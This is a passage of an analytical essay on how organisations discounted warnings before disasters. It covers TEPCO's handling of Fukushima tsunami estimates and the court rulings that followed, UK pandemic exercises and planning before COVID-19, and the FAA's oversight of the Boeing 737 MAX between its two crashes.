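Watertight doors were already a known precaution. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the Tokyo District Court found in 2022 that TEPCO had made some rooms at Fukushima watertight and that other companies had done the same at their plants. The court thought the work would have taken about two years, so if TEPCO had begun in the summer of 2008, it would have finished more than six months before the March 2011 tsunami.

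The accident gives some support to the case for higher ground. Units 5 and 6 stood at 13 metres instead of 10, the water around them was only about 0.5 to 1.5 metres deep, and Unit 6 kept an emergency generator. Neither reactor melted down, but both were already shut down, which made them easier to save. Two other plants on the same coast, Onagawa and Tokai, had better protection and also survived.

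### More study

In July 2008 Sakae Muto, then deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers whether the 15.7-metre estimate was appropriate. His superior, Ichiro Takekuro, agreed in August. TEPCO had been examining ways to protect the plant and stopped that work when it referred the question. Asking for a second opinion was reasonable, but the work on protection could have continued in the meantime. By making protection wait for research, TEPCO decided to run the plant as before, and no one had to argue that the plant was safe enough without protection.

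TEPCO did not treat the referral as urgent either. By its own account, it made the request to the Society in June 2009, eleven months after Muto's decision. TEPCO described the 2008 figures as trial calculations based on "hypothetical assumptions", partly because the Society's method did not include a tsunami from the trench off Fukushima. This reasoning was close to circular, because the committee's assessment mattered to TEPCO for describing a source that the method had left out, and TEPCO then treated the omission as a reason to doubt the source. Miura noted that the method's main purpose was to standardize the calculation, and that the division of the trench into zones does not seem to have been a major topic when the method was written.

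More study could only partly reduce the uncertainty, because history recorded just three such earthquakes and an expert panel could not add to that record. Looking for older tsunamis in the sediment could provide more evidence, as the Jogan research did. That research gave TEPCO more cause for concern, since even the lower Jogan figure was well above the 2002 estimate of 5.7 metres.

The best argument for waiting is that it seemed to carry little risk. At 0.2% a year, the chance of the earthquake happening during a three-year study was about 0.6%. A wall built in haste to the wrong design would have wasted a lot of money, and a shutdown would have deprived the region of electricity. These are good reasons not to start building a wall in 2008.

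Those reasons are much weaker grounds for taking no interim measures. The Tokyo District Court later put TEPCO's losses at 13.3 trillion yen. With a 0.2% yearly chance of losing that much, the expected loss is about 27 billion yen a year. If TEPCO cut this by three quarters for its doubts about the committee, and then by half because a flood might not disable the cooling, more than 3 billion yen a year would remain. TEPCO could not have known the exact loss in 2008, but it knew that a meltdown would be ruinous. Sealing doors while the experts deliberated was probably worth the money.

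In February 2009 the company's chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and its president, Masataka Shimizu, heard at a meeting that a tsunami of about 14 metres could hit the plant. They left the nuclear division's decision in place. Because the warning had reached top management, structural secrecy explains less here than it does for Challenger.

### A regulator that accepted the company's answer

In 2002, soon after the committee published its assessment, the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), asked TEPCO about the plant's safety. TEPCO replied that no tsunami earthquake had occurred off Fukushima in recorded history and that such earthquakes happened only in certain places. NISA told TEPCO to find out why the committee thought otherwise.

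TEPCO consulted one member of the committee's expert panel, who said the panel had decided such earthquakes could happen anywhere, despite his or her objection. TEPCO then told NISA that the civil engineers' method gave no basis for assuming such an earthquake off Fukushima, and that TEPCO would deal with the matter through probability theory. NISA accepted this. The exchange took less than a month, and Miura concluded that NISA had not properly checked TEPCO's explanation for itself.

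Later warnings also had little effect. NISA received reports of flooding at foreign nuclear plants, and an examination of what a tsunami would do at Fukushima Daiichi, through study groups it ran with another public body. It left the problem to the general recheck it had ordered in 2006. Four and a half years after that order, TEPCO had still not submitted its final report for the plant.

NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The government argued in court that the minister had no authority to order changes to the basic design of a licensed reactor. Miura rejected this reading of the law and wrote that in practice no organization had been responsible for using that authority. The civil engineers were not fully independent of the industry either, since the subcommittee that wrote the 2002 method included researchers from TEPCO and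 other electric companies.

A commission appointed by Japan's parliament investigated in 2012 and called the relationship between NISA and TEPCO "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it supervised, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident*. The commission traced the causes to organizations and rules that supported "faulty rationales for decisions and actions", rather than to the competence of individuals (quoted in beSpacific's *Report*). Yet it also found that NISA and TEPCO's management had "deliberately postponed" decisions (quoted in Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel*, 2012).

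The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) put more weight on a shared assumption among operators, regulators and government that Japanese plants were too safe for such an accident to happen. The two inquiries differ much as the two accounts of Challenger do, in which managers either knew the danger or had learned not to see it. The 2008 referral fits both explanations, because a manager who believes the plant is safe and one who only wants to avoid the expense can each sincerely ask for a better estimate. A more independent regulator could have set a deadline and required sealed doors in the meantime, whichever kind of manager it was dealing with.

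### What the courts decided

| Date | Court | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Supreme Court | Did the state owe residents compensation? | No, by three to one |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Did former executives owe TEPCO damages? | Yes, 13.3 trillion yen |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Were former executives criminally negligent? | No, acquittals final |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Did former executives owe TEPCO damages? | No, award overturned |

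The defence has won most of the important cases, though not always for the same reason. The courts disagreed about how reliable the 2002 assessment was, how quickly TEPCO had to respond to it, and whether a response would have prevented the accident.

There were serious grounds for doubting the Earthquake Research Committee's assessment. In 2003 the committee itself graded the assessment's reliability C, or "slightly low", both for where such an earthquake might occur and for how likely it was. Some seismologists thought that the northern and southern parts of the trench behaved differently. Like TEPCO, a government disaster council did not rely on the assessment. In 2006 it left earthquakes off Fukushima out of its planning because the historical record did not show them recurring there.

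Prosecutors had twice declined to bring criminal charges, but a citizens' panel forced a trial over deaths including those of 44 hospital patients during the evacuation. The trial court acquitted three former executives in 2019, doubting that the assessment was "objectively reliable", according to CNIC's *News Watch*, the newsletter of a Japanese anti-nuclear group. The Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro final in March 2025. Katsumata had died in 2024. A criminal court decides whether to punish individuals, so the acquittals do not establish that the 2008 decision was prudent.

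The Tokyo District Court, hearing the shareholders' civil suit, found instead that the assessment had "considerable scientific reliability" because the country's leading experts had compiled it. The court called Muto's referral a "failure to take action". Miura took a similar view of the C grade, which he attributed to a shortage of data. He reasoned that reactor safety rules cover extremely rare tsunamis, so a regulator cannot wait until experts agree on one. He seems right, because a low grade meant that the estimate could be too low as well as too high. The 2011 earthquake was far larger than the committee had expected.

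When the Tokyo High Court overturned the award, it accepted that TEPCO should have respected the assessment. But according to Nuclear Engineering International, the presiding judge, Toshikazu Kino, said the assessment did not give the company a sufficient basis for rushing into construction, and that the tsunami was "not foreseeable". *Court Denies Responsibility of TEPCO Managers* (2025), a summary of the ruling by the blogger hi7664taku, reports that the court thought only stopping the reactors would have prevented the accident, and that managers needed credible grounds for such a drastic measure.

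If this summary is right, the two courts were partly answering different questions. How reliable an estimate must be before it obliges a company to act depends on the action, and shutting down a large power plant requires much stronger evidence than fitting watertight doors. The District Court was considering the doors when it found the evidence sufficient, whereas the High Court found it insufficient to justify a shutdown.

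The shareholders' lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, said they would appeal to the Supreme Court. He objected that "no major earthquake has ever been accurately predicted in advance", and that requiring firm foreseeability could therefore excuse almost any inaction. The High Court did not require an exact prediction, but Kawai's point is a good objection to any standard that disregards estimates because they are uncertain.

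The residents' claims against the state failed on a different point, whether government action would have prevented the accident. Before the case reached the Supreme Court, high courts had ruled against the state in three of four lawsuits, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. The Supreme Court accepted the 15.7-metre figure as a reasonable estimate with a margin for safety. But the majority reasoned that if the minister had ordered TEPCO to act on it, TEPCO would probably have built a wall designed mainly to stop water from the southeast. The majority concluded that the real tsunami would have come over the eastern side and might well have caused a similar accident.

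Justice Hiroyuki Kanno added that before 2011 experts had not considered watertight doors a reliable defence. He compared the state to a hospital that lacks a device no other hospital has installed. Even so, he found it hard not to feel that TEPCO and the government had been "excessively slow".

Justice Koichi Kusano made the opposite assumption and asked what a tsunami of the predicted size would have done. He examined each reactor and concluded that such a tsunami would probably not have caused a meltdown. The earthquake that produced it would have shaken the ground too weakly to cut the outside power lines, and most of the switchboards in Units 1 and 2 would probably have stayed dry. Unit 3 would have been safe partly because it happened to be drawing its power through Unit 2 that day, and Unit 4 because it happened to be out of operation.

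Kusano wrote that these coincidences horrified him and that depending on them could be strong evidence that the state had failed in its duty. His analysis lowers the estimated chance that the predicted earthquake would have damaged a core. But the plant would have met the IAEA's target only if its reactors could survive more than 95% of such earthquakes, and he did not claim anything close to that.

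Miura thought the majority had considered too narrow a response. The 2008 calculation showed waves of around 10 metres in front of the eastern side, level with the ground. He argued that a careful designer would therefore have protected that side too, and that TEPCO would have had to seal the rooms holding the emergency power equipment until the wall was ready. The water entered the main buildings through doors and other openings, without significantly damaging their walls and pillars. Watertight doors had lacked expert support, but he pointed out that TEPCO had not published its estimate, so experts had no occasion to discuss how to respond to it.

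His account of the doors is more persuasive than the majority's, although nobody can prove that they would have held against water twice as deep as predicted. The majority's argument also has little bearing on the 2008 decision. The state may not have to pay compensation if a precaution would have failed against a larger tsunami than anyone expected, but that does not show that TEPCO gave enough weight to the tsunami that was expected.

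Lower courts have continued to follow the 2022 ruling. On 2 September 2026, the Osaka District Court found the state not liable and ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to 103 people (Jiji Press, *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*, 2026). On 28 October, the Tokyo District Court also rejected a claim against the state and awarded 212 people a total of a little over 63 million yen from TEPCO, or about 300,000 yen each (Caixin, *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手*, 2026).

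TEPCO has to pay in such cases because Japanese law makes nuclear operators liable whether or not they were negligent. But the law required operators to arrange only 120 billion yen in insurance or deposits for each site in advance, less than 1% of the losses for which the District Court held the executives responsible. The state could help cover losses above that sum, and by 2022 it had provided TEPCO with about 10 trillion yen in financial assistance.

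## Pandemic exercises and plans before COVID-19

TEPCO could argue that its tsunami estimate rested on a doubtful assumption, but British ministers could not say the same about a pandemic, because influenza had been at the top of their own National Risk Register for years. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its first report, *Module 1 report* (2024), that the UK had been ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency and had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She rejected the belief, held by many people in Britain and abroad in 2019, that the country was among the best prepared in the world.

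Hallett lists six respiratory pandemics between 1889 and 2019, or about one every 22 years, which implies roughly a one in five chance of a new one during a five-year parliament. Most were fairly mild in Britain, but those that began in 1889 and 1918 each killed more than 100,000 people there. Two severe pandemics in 130 years suggest a yearly chance of about 1.5%, more than seven times that of the earthquake TEPCO was asked to consider. Two events are weak evidence for a rate, but nobody in government was claiming that the true figure was negligible. A coronavirus rather than influenza may have caused the 1889 pandemic.

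### Exercise Alice, February 2016

In 2015 South Korea had a large outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease that kills about a third of those known to have caught it. England's chief medical officer, Sally Davies, wanted to know how the health service would manage a similar outbreak. Public Health England's *The report on Exercise Alice* (2016) describes the one-day discussion that 32 health officials held as a result. In the scenario, a group of travellers came home from Saudi Arabia, and ten days later three of them went to different hospitals with flu-like symptoms. The outbreak then grew to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts.

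The officials spent much of the day on protective equipment and quarantine. They wanted to know how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people, and they could not agree on whether Britain should isolate people by force or ask them to stay at home. They ended with 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea, a plan comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation, and a way to expand laboratory testing.

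The report's column for the person or body responsible for each action is empty. Hallett found that the Department of Health, which had commissioned the exercise, never allocated the actions. Its most senior civil servant, Christopher Wormald, told her that the department had partly pursued some of them. It did not finish the South Korean paper or the quarantine plan. By September 2016 the department had also paused separate work on East Asian quarantine methods while it reordered its priorities.

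The UK Health Security Agency's *Freedom of Information requests* (2022) gives a more favourable account of its predecessor, Public Health England. Staff had developed a test procedure, which they used when a traveller brought MERS to England in August 2018, and had published guidance on tracing and sampling contacts. The agency added that four of the 12 actions were outside Public Health England's remit. Both accounts can be true. Public Health England did the parts that resembled its ordinary work, and nobody was responsible for making sure that others did the rest.

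Few people outside the health bodies knew what Alice had shown. Ministers received routine updates on pandemic preparedness, but government records show no minister receiving the report itself until December 2020, after a freedom of information request. The association that represents local councils first heard of Alice in autumn 2022. Its chief executive told Hallett that knowing about the quarantine question would have changed local planning. This is structural secrecy in Vaughan's sense, since the report could fail to reach the people able to use it even if nobody hid it.

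Completing all 12 actions would have given officials a worked-out position on quarantine, and some knowledge of a country that had used it, before they had to decide in a hurry. It would not have made Britain ready for COVID-19. Alice involved 50 patients, and a plan for 650 contacts would not have been enough for millions.

### Exercise Cygnus, October 2016

Cygnus was much larger. More than 950 people from 13 government departments, the health services, local emergency partnerships and six prisons took part over three days, according to Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the published version of the exercise report. They rehearsed the response to an influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and could cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. Ministers attended simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

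The exercise began in the seventh week of the imaginary pandemic, when a vaccine had been ordered but had not arrived. Participants therefore practised coping with mass illness but not stopping the virus early.

The organizers concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". They listed 22 lessons under four headings: a single plan for the whole response, emergency legislation, a better understanding of how the public would react, and the capacity to move staff and other resources to where they were needed. Local officials doubted, for example, that care homes could take the patients hospitals planned to discharge to free up beds.

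The scenario, which officials had more than three years before the pandemic, was close to COVID-19 in severity. If half the population caught the disease, 200,000 to 400,000 deaths would mean that it killed about 0.6% to 1.2% of those infected. Hallett's figure for COVID-19 is 0.67% to 1.18%. By June 2023 the UK had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving COVID-19, which is within the scenario's range.

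In February 2017 a committee of ministers chaired by the prime minister, Theresa May, discussed the results. Hallett found no reference in that meeting to the main conclusion, that the country could not cope. The ministers did ask officials to look at several kinds of pandemic, at keeping non-essential workers at home, and at "more radical measures" against transmission. The officials' work plan two months later left out all three.

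A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board was to finish the work by early 2018. In April 2018 the two ministers responsible for it reported that there was more to do and set out another year of work. From November 2018 the board did not meet for a year. The ministers' committee never met again. In *PPP* (2023), an internal paper written about two years after Cygnus and later published by the Inquiry, officials asked a board to support postponing a planned tabletop exercise, to agree to another influenza exercise in 2022, and to consider closing outstanding Cygnus lessons "where appropriate".

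By June 2020, after the first wave of COVID-19 had peaked, the government had fully dealt with eight of the 22 lessons and partly dealt with six. Work on the other eight was continuing. The UK Government's *Annex A* describes the same record more favourably, stating that ministers accepted every recommendation and that actions on all 22 "have been taken forward". That wording is consistent with the count because it is accurate even for lessons on which work has only started.

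Some of the finished work was valuable. Officials had drafted an emergency bill for an influenza pandemic, which became the initial basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020. They had also widened three standby research contracts to cover diseases other than influenza. The unfinished work included plans for extra capacity in health and social care, which was among the weakest points found in Cygnus.

### Crimson Contagion, 2019

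The US Department of Health and Human Services ran an influenza exercise, Crimson Contagion, between January and August 2019. In the scenario, tourists carried a new virus home from China and the first American case appeared in Chicago. The planners projected 110 million infections, 7.7 million hospitalizations and 586,000 deaths.

In a draft report that October, the department described confusion over which federal agency was in charge, a lack of money, and shortages of protective equipment and ventilators that American manufacturers could not quickly fill. The New York Times published the findings in March 2020 in *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*. COVID-19 eventually killed more than a million Americans.

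Crimson Contagion is weaker evidence of discounting than Cygnus, because the department had only about three months between the draft report and the first American case of COVID-19. That was enough time to settle who was in charge, but not to build new factories.

### Planning for the wrong version of a known hazard

Britain's national risk assessments contained one "reasonable worst-case scenario" for pandemic influenza and another for any new infectious disease. Hallett sets out the numbers officials assumed for each.

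| Risk assessment | Deaths, pandemic influenza | Deaths, new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

COVID-19 belonged in the right-hand column, and its UK death toll was over a thousand times the 2019 figure. That figure came from the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, in which another coronavirus killed 774 people worldwide before health workers contained it. The government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of such diseases beyond a SARS-like event, but the Department of Health still based the scenario on SARS alone. A single contained outbreak is weak evidence of how bad the next one could be, just as 24 safe shuttle flights were weak evidence that the next launch would be safe. SARS was also easier to contain than COVID-19, because few people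 caught it without showing symptoms.

Planners using the influenza scenario also assumed that half the population would fall ill and did not consider what the government might do to prevent it. Planning therefore concentrated on treating patients and managing deaths, and nobody built a testing and contact tracing system that could expand to serve a whole country. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in 2013 that officials used the risk assessment unevenly for prevention. He raised the issue twice more in 2014 and told the Inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record".

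Between 2008 and 2019, risk assessments repeatedly stated that the Department of Health had a national contingency plan for SARS, which is caused by a coronavirus. Hallett asked for the plan but received only interim plans belonging to individual health agencies, and said she was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

Putting influenza first was reasonable. Experts across the Western world considered it the greatest danger, and Hallett agrees that it was and still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit for emergency planning, told the Inquiry that her staff lacked the capacity to plan for many kinds of pandemic. A pandemic like COVID-19 could have been foreseen, although some witnesses called it a "black swan". SARS and MERS had both appeared since 2002, and in 2018 the World Health Organization added "Disease X", an unknown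 future infection, to its list of research priorities. Adding one scenario, for a coronavirus that spread as easily as influenza, would have filled most of the gap in planning.

South Korea and Taiwan had built the missing systems. After MERS, South Korea created a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and it used them in January 2020. But both governments knew the danger from serious outbreaks of their own. Britain's nearest equivalent, the 2009 swine flu pandemic, was mild, with 457 officially recorded deaths. A review the following year warned that a more severe virus would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. Hallett found that the experience still gave governments a false sense of security.

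Planning for the wrong scenario explains only part of Britain's failure, because the country had not finished preparing for the influenza pandemic it expected. Exercises had shown problems with care homes, hospital capacity and protective equipment, all of which would have mattered in an influenza pandemic too.

### Advisers who answered the questions they were given

Britain had plenty of experts who knew that coronaviruses were dangerous, but Hallett found that the government seldom asked them about it. The Department of Health set the agenda of its advisory group on new respiratory viruses, and Peter Horby, who chaired the group from 2018, said members were not expected or explicitly encouraged to go beyond it. Another member, the virologist Wendy Barclay, said the work the department set filled the meetings and left no time for the unexpected. The vaccination committee's chairman could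 not recall the department asking for advice on any pandemic except influenza.

Jonathan Van-Tam, a former chairman of the respiratory virus group, defended the arrangement. He thought an advisory committee should answer the questions put to it, and that departments should choose those questions more carefully. This has practical advantages, since a committee that sets its own agenda may neglect what ministers urgently need. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, suggested spending about 80% of the time on the government's questions and the rest on matters it had not raised, and Hallett agreed with him.

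Ministers could also have raised challenges. Oliver Letwin, who had been responsible for resilience policy, said it would have been absurd for him to overrule scientists, but in retrospect he thought he should have asked whether they had "asked the right questions". Matt Hancock, the health secretary from 2018, said the existence of the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board had reassured him, but the board went a year without meeting during his first 18 months in office.

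Experts answered questions about influenza, officials turned the answers into influenza plans, and ministers saw that plans existed. This division of labour made it less likely that anyone would object. At Thiokol, by contrast, engineers did object, and managers overrode them.

### Whether preparedness scores predicted outcomes

Outside assessors had encouraged the government's confidence. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organization, and Johns Hopkins University published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and the UK second. Both went on to have higher death rates from COVID-19 than many countries ranked far below them.

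Two countries are too few to show whether the scores were useful, and comparing scores with reported deaths is misleading because rich countries, which tend to score well, also have older populations and count their dead more completely. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators tried to allow for such differences in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), which covered 177 countries up to September 2021. They found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections.

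Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) found a more favourable result in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. They used estimates of excess deaths, which include deaths governments failed to report, and adjusted for age. Countries with higher scores then tended to have lower mortality, although the United States did much worse than its score suggested. Several of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which is a reason for some caution but does not make their adjustments wrong.

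The index probably measures something useful on average, since laboratories and trained staff help when a government uses them, but it was a poor guide to whether a particular government would use them. Discussing Britain's ranking, Hallett asks what the country was "prepared for". She answers that it was ready to carry out its 2011 influenza strategy, which ministers abandoned almost as soon as the pandemic began.

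### Votes, staff and money

Elected governments also have a political reason to neglect preparation. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra examined it in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) by estimating how federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness each affected the vote for the president's party. They used county-level results from American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 and controlled for disaster damage.

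Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief but gave no detectable reward for spending on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. A president who wanted votes therefore had more reason to fund relief after a disaster than preparedness before it.

The 15-dollar figure comes from natural disasters such as storms and floods, so it cannot be applied directly to pandemics. The study was also observational, and places that receive preparedness money may differ from others in ways its models do not account for. In Britain, unelected civil servants made many of the relevant decisions, though voters' indifference may help explain why few ministers pressed them. Preparing for a pandemic that turns out to be mild can even hurt a politician, as the US government found after its 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign.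 At Exercise Alice, participants worried that the public would remember the 2009 swine flu response as an overreaction.

Officials told the Inquiry that a more immediate reason for the delays was other urgent work. From 2018 the government moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. A no-deal exit had a fixed date only months away and a substantial chance of happening, whereas a severe pandemic had perhaps a 1.5% chance in any year. Moving people to the nearer problem for a few months was sensible, and some of the work, such as planning how to reassign staff in a crisis, also helped in the pandemic.

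But the programme was in trouble before Yellowhammer. In August 2017 Hammond warned the national security adviser that the Department of Health was not committing enough staff and money. Hallett concluded that the Cygnus work would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer. And a small yearly chance can still deserve a lot of attention. A 1.5% yearly chance of 200,000 deaths, the low end of the Cygnus range, means about 3,000 expected deaths a year, well above the number killed on Britain's roads.

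The officials' defence is stronger for some omissions than for others. Keeping hospital beds and laboratories idle for decades is expensive, and a government could reasonably have decided against some of it. Hallett says that investment in testing and tracing would "plainly have been worthwhile", but she made that judgement knowing how much damage COVID-19 had done. The hardest omissions to defend are inexpensive measures, such as the watertight doors at Fukushima or a briefing paper on South Korea, which would have taken one or two people a few weeks.

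### Changes since the pandemic

The government began to correct some of these faults before Hallett reported. Its 2022 risk assessment included more general pandemic scenarios, and a new biological security strategy followed in 2023. Hallett welcomed both but criticized the strategy for lacking deadlines. She was harsher about a 2022 national resilience framework, some of whose actions extended to 2030. A senior official told her that the framework came with no new money and that "there might be less money".

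She made ten recommendations, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* lists with their deadlines. They include risk assessments based on several scenarios, outside "red teams" to challenge official advice, and an independent body to assess preparedness, which was to start work in interim form by July 2025. Another, which addresses what went wrong with Alice, is that governments should publish a report within three months of any exercise and, within six months, an action plan stating who will take each step.

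All four UK governments replied by the January 2025 deadline. The UK government sent a progress update that July and another, as an online dashboard, in January 2026. In its 2026 response to the Inquiry's second report, it said it was acting on Hallett's findings. Hallett had recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. The UK government held Exercise Pegasus in autumn 2025, the first such exercise since Cygnus nine years earlier.

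## The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

Unlike pandemic planners, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to judge a hazard that had just killed 189 people. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff. Five weeks later the FAA estimated how many more of the aircraft would crash if the software involved wasn't fixed. It let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and on 10 March 2019 one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

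The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That is a reason to be cautious about its judgements of motive, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing and FAA records.

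### What the software did

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft in response. Instead, it put larger engines on the 737, a 1960s design that sits close to the ground. To make room, engineers mounted the engines further forward and higher up. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high, engine thrust could now pitch the nose up further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose their lift. In one test manoeuvre, the control column also slackened, although FAA rules required smooth resistance.

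Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor on the fuselage showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed and gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and could do so repeatedly. On the Lion Air flight it did this more than 20 times.

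Boeing accepted a single sensor because it had not classified MCAS as safety-critical and counted on the pilots to catch a failure. Relying on one sensor was easier to defend for the first version, which worked only at high speed, in conditions rare on airline flights, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

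Boeing already had a safer version of MCAS on the Air Force's KC-46 tanker. That version took data from at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the stick.

### Warnings before certification

Boeing's staff had identified the main dangers before the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

| Date | Finding or question | Boeing's response |
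|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to react to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic" | Noted it in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 |
| December 2015 | An engineer asked whether one failed sensor could mislead MCAS | Kept the single sensor |
| June 2016 | A member of staff asked what MCAS would do with faulty sensor data | A colleague answered, wrongly, that it would shut down at once |
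| June 2016 | An engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue | A colleague thought not, but added that a pilot could end up with the stabilizer far out of position |

The simulator finding matters most because the design relied on pilots as the backup, and FAA guidance assumed they would react within four seconds. Boeing's documents gave four seconds as the typical reaction time, so the slow pilot in the simulator may have been unusual. But that pilot was a professional test pilot, and in a fleet of thousands, an unusually slow pilot will eventually have to respond to a failed sensor. Boeing found no record of sharing the result with the FAA and told the committee that no rule had required it to.

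Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the stronger MCAS in 2016. He told the committee that he had not known at the time that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the simulator test had gone badly. He had relied on the program's engineers, none of whom reported to him.

Boeing also had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on 191 more, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In June 2013 employees noted that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.

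On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved a stronger version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The FAA official who agreed to this did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly identified the system by name to regulators and airlines and described it as new, and that FAA staff had observed the expanded version in flight tests. The committee accepted that Boeing had disclosed some of this. Boeing's account is a fair answer to the charge that it concealed MCAS from the FAA altogether, but it does not explain why pilots had no description of the system or why the FAA never received the simulator result.

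### Delegated oversight

Under delegated oversight, the FAA authorizes some of an aircraft manufacturer's employees to check compliance on the agency's behalf. These employees remain on the company's payroll but are supposed to represent the FAA's interests. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept control of the two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated approval of one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017.

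The engineer who asked about a failed sensor in 2015 was an authorized representative. At least four representatives knew about the simulator result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of international regulators, found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that were not in contact with one another. The panel thought the FAA would probably have required a formal paper on MCAS if the agency's technical staff had fully understood the system. The FAA produced 88 such papers on the MAX, but none specifically on MCAS.

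FAA managers also overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour. On the MAX, the dispute was about protecting the rudder cable if an engine broke apart. On Boeing's 787, it was about copper foil that carried lightning current away from the fuel in the wings. Boeing built about 40 sets of wings without some of the foil before the FAA had approved its removal. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing rejected the change on 22 February 2019 because its experts saw a greater risk of fuel igniting. Boeing appealed, and managers reversed the decision a week later.

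Managers had the right to do this, such disputes were fairly rare, and the engineers were not necessarily right. But in a memo that June, an FAA employee complained that managers were handing a 787 safety assessment to Boeing because the FAA could not keep up with the delivery schedule.

The best evidence in favour of delegation is the safety record of American airlines. The FAA told Congress in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) that the risk of a fatal commercial accident in the United States had fallen by 94% since 1997, and that one airline passenger had died in more than 90 million flights over ten years. Delegation was part of the system that achieved this, but the record came mostly from older aircraft and could not show that a new flight-control system was safe. Barkett and colleagues argue that decades of successful collaboration had led the FAA to trust Boeing instead of verifying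 its work, and they see the same weakness in AI labs that assess their own models.

### The estimate of 15 more crashes

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots what to do if the stabilizer moved on its own. FAA staff had mentioned MCAS in a draft but deleted the reference. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days later, after they asked about it.

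On 3 December FAA staff estimated that, with the directive in force and the software unchanged, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life, killing more than 2,900 people. The public learned of the estimate a year later, when the House committee released it on 11 December 2019, FlightGlobal reported.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure puts the fleet's life at 30 years, which means about one crash every two years. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives 15.4 crashes over about 45 years, or one every three years. Both rates are averages for the full fleet of 4,800, but fewer than 400 MAXs were in service by March 2019.

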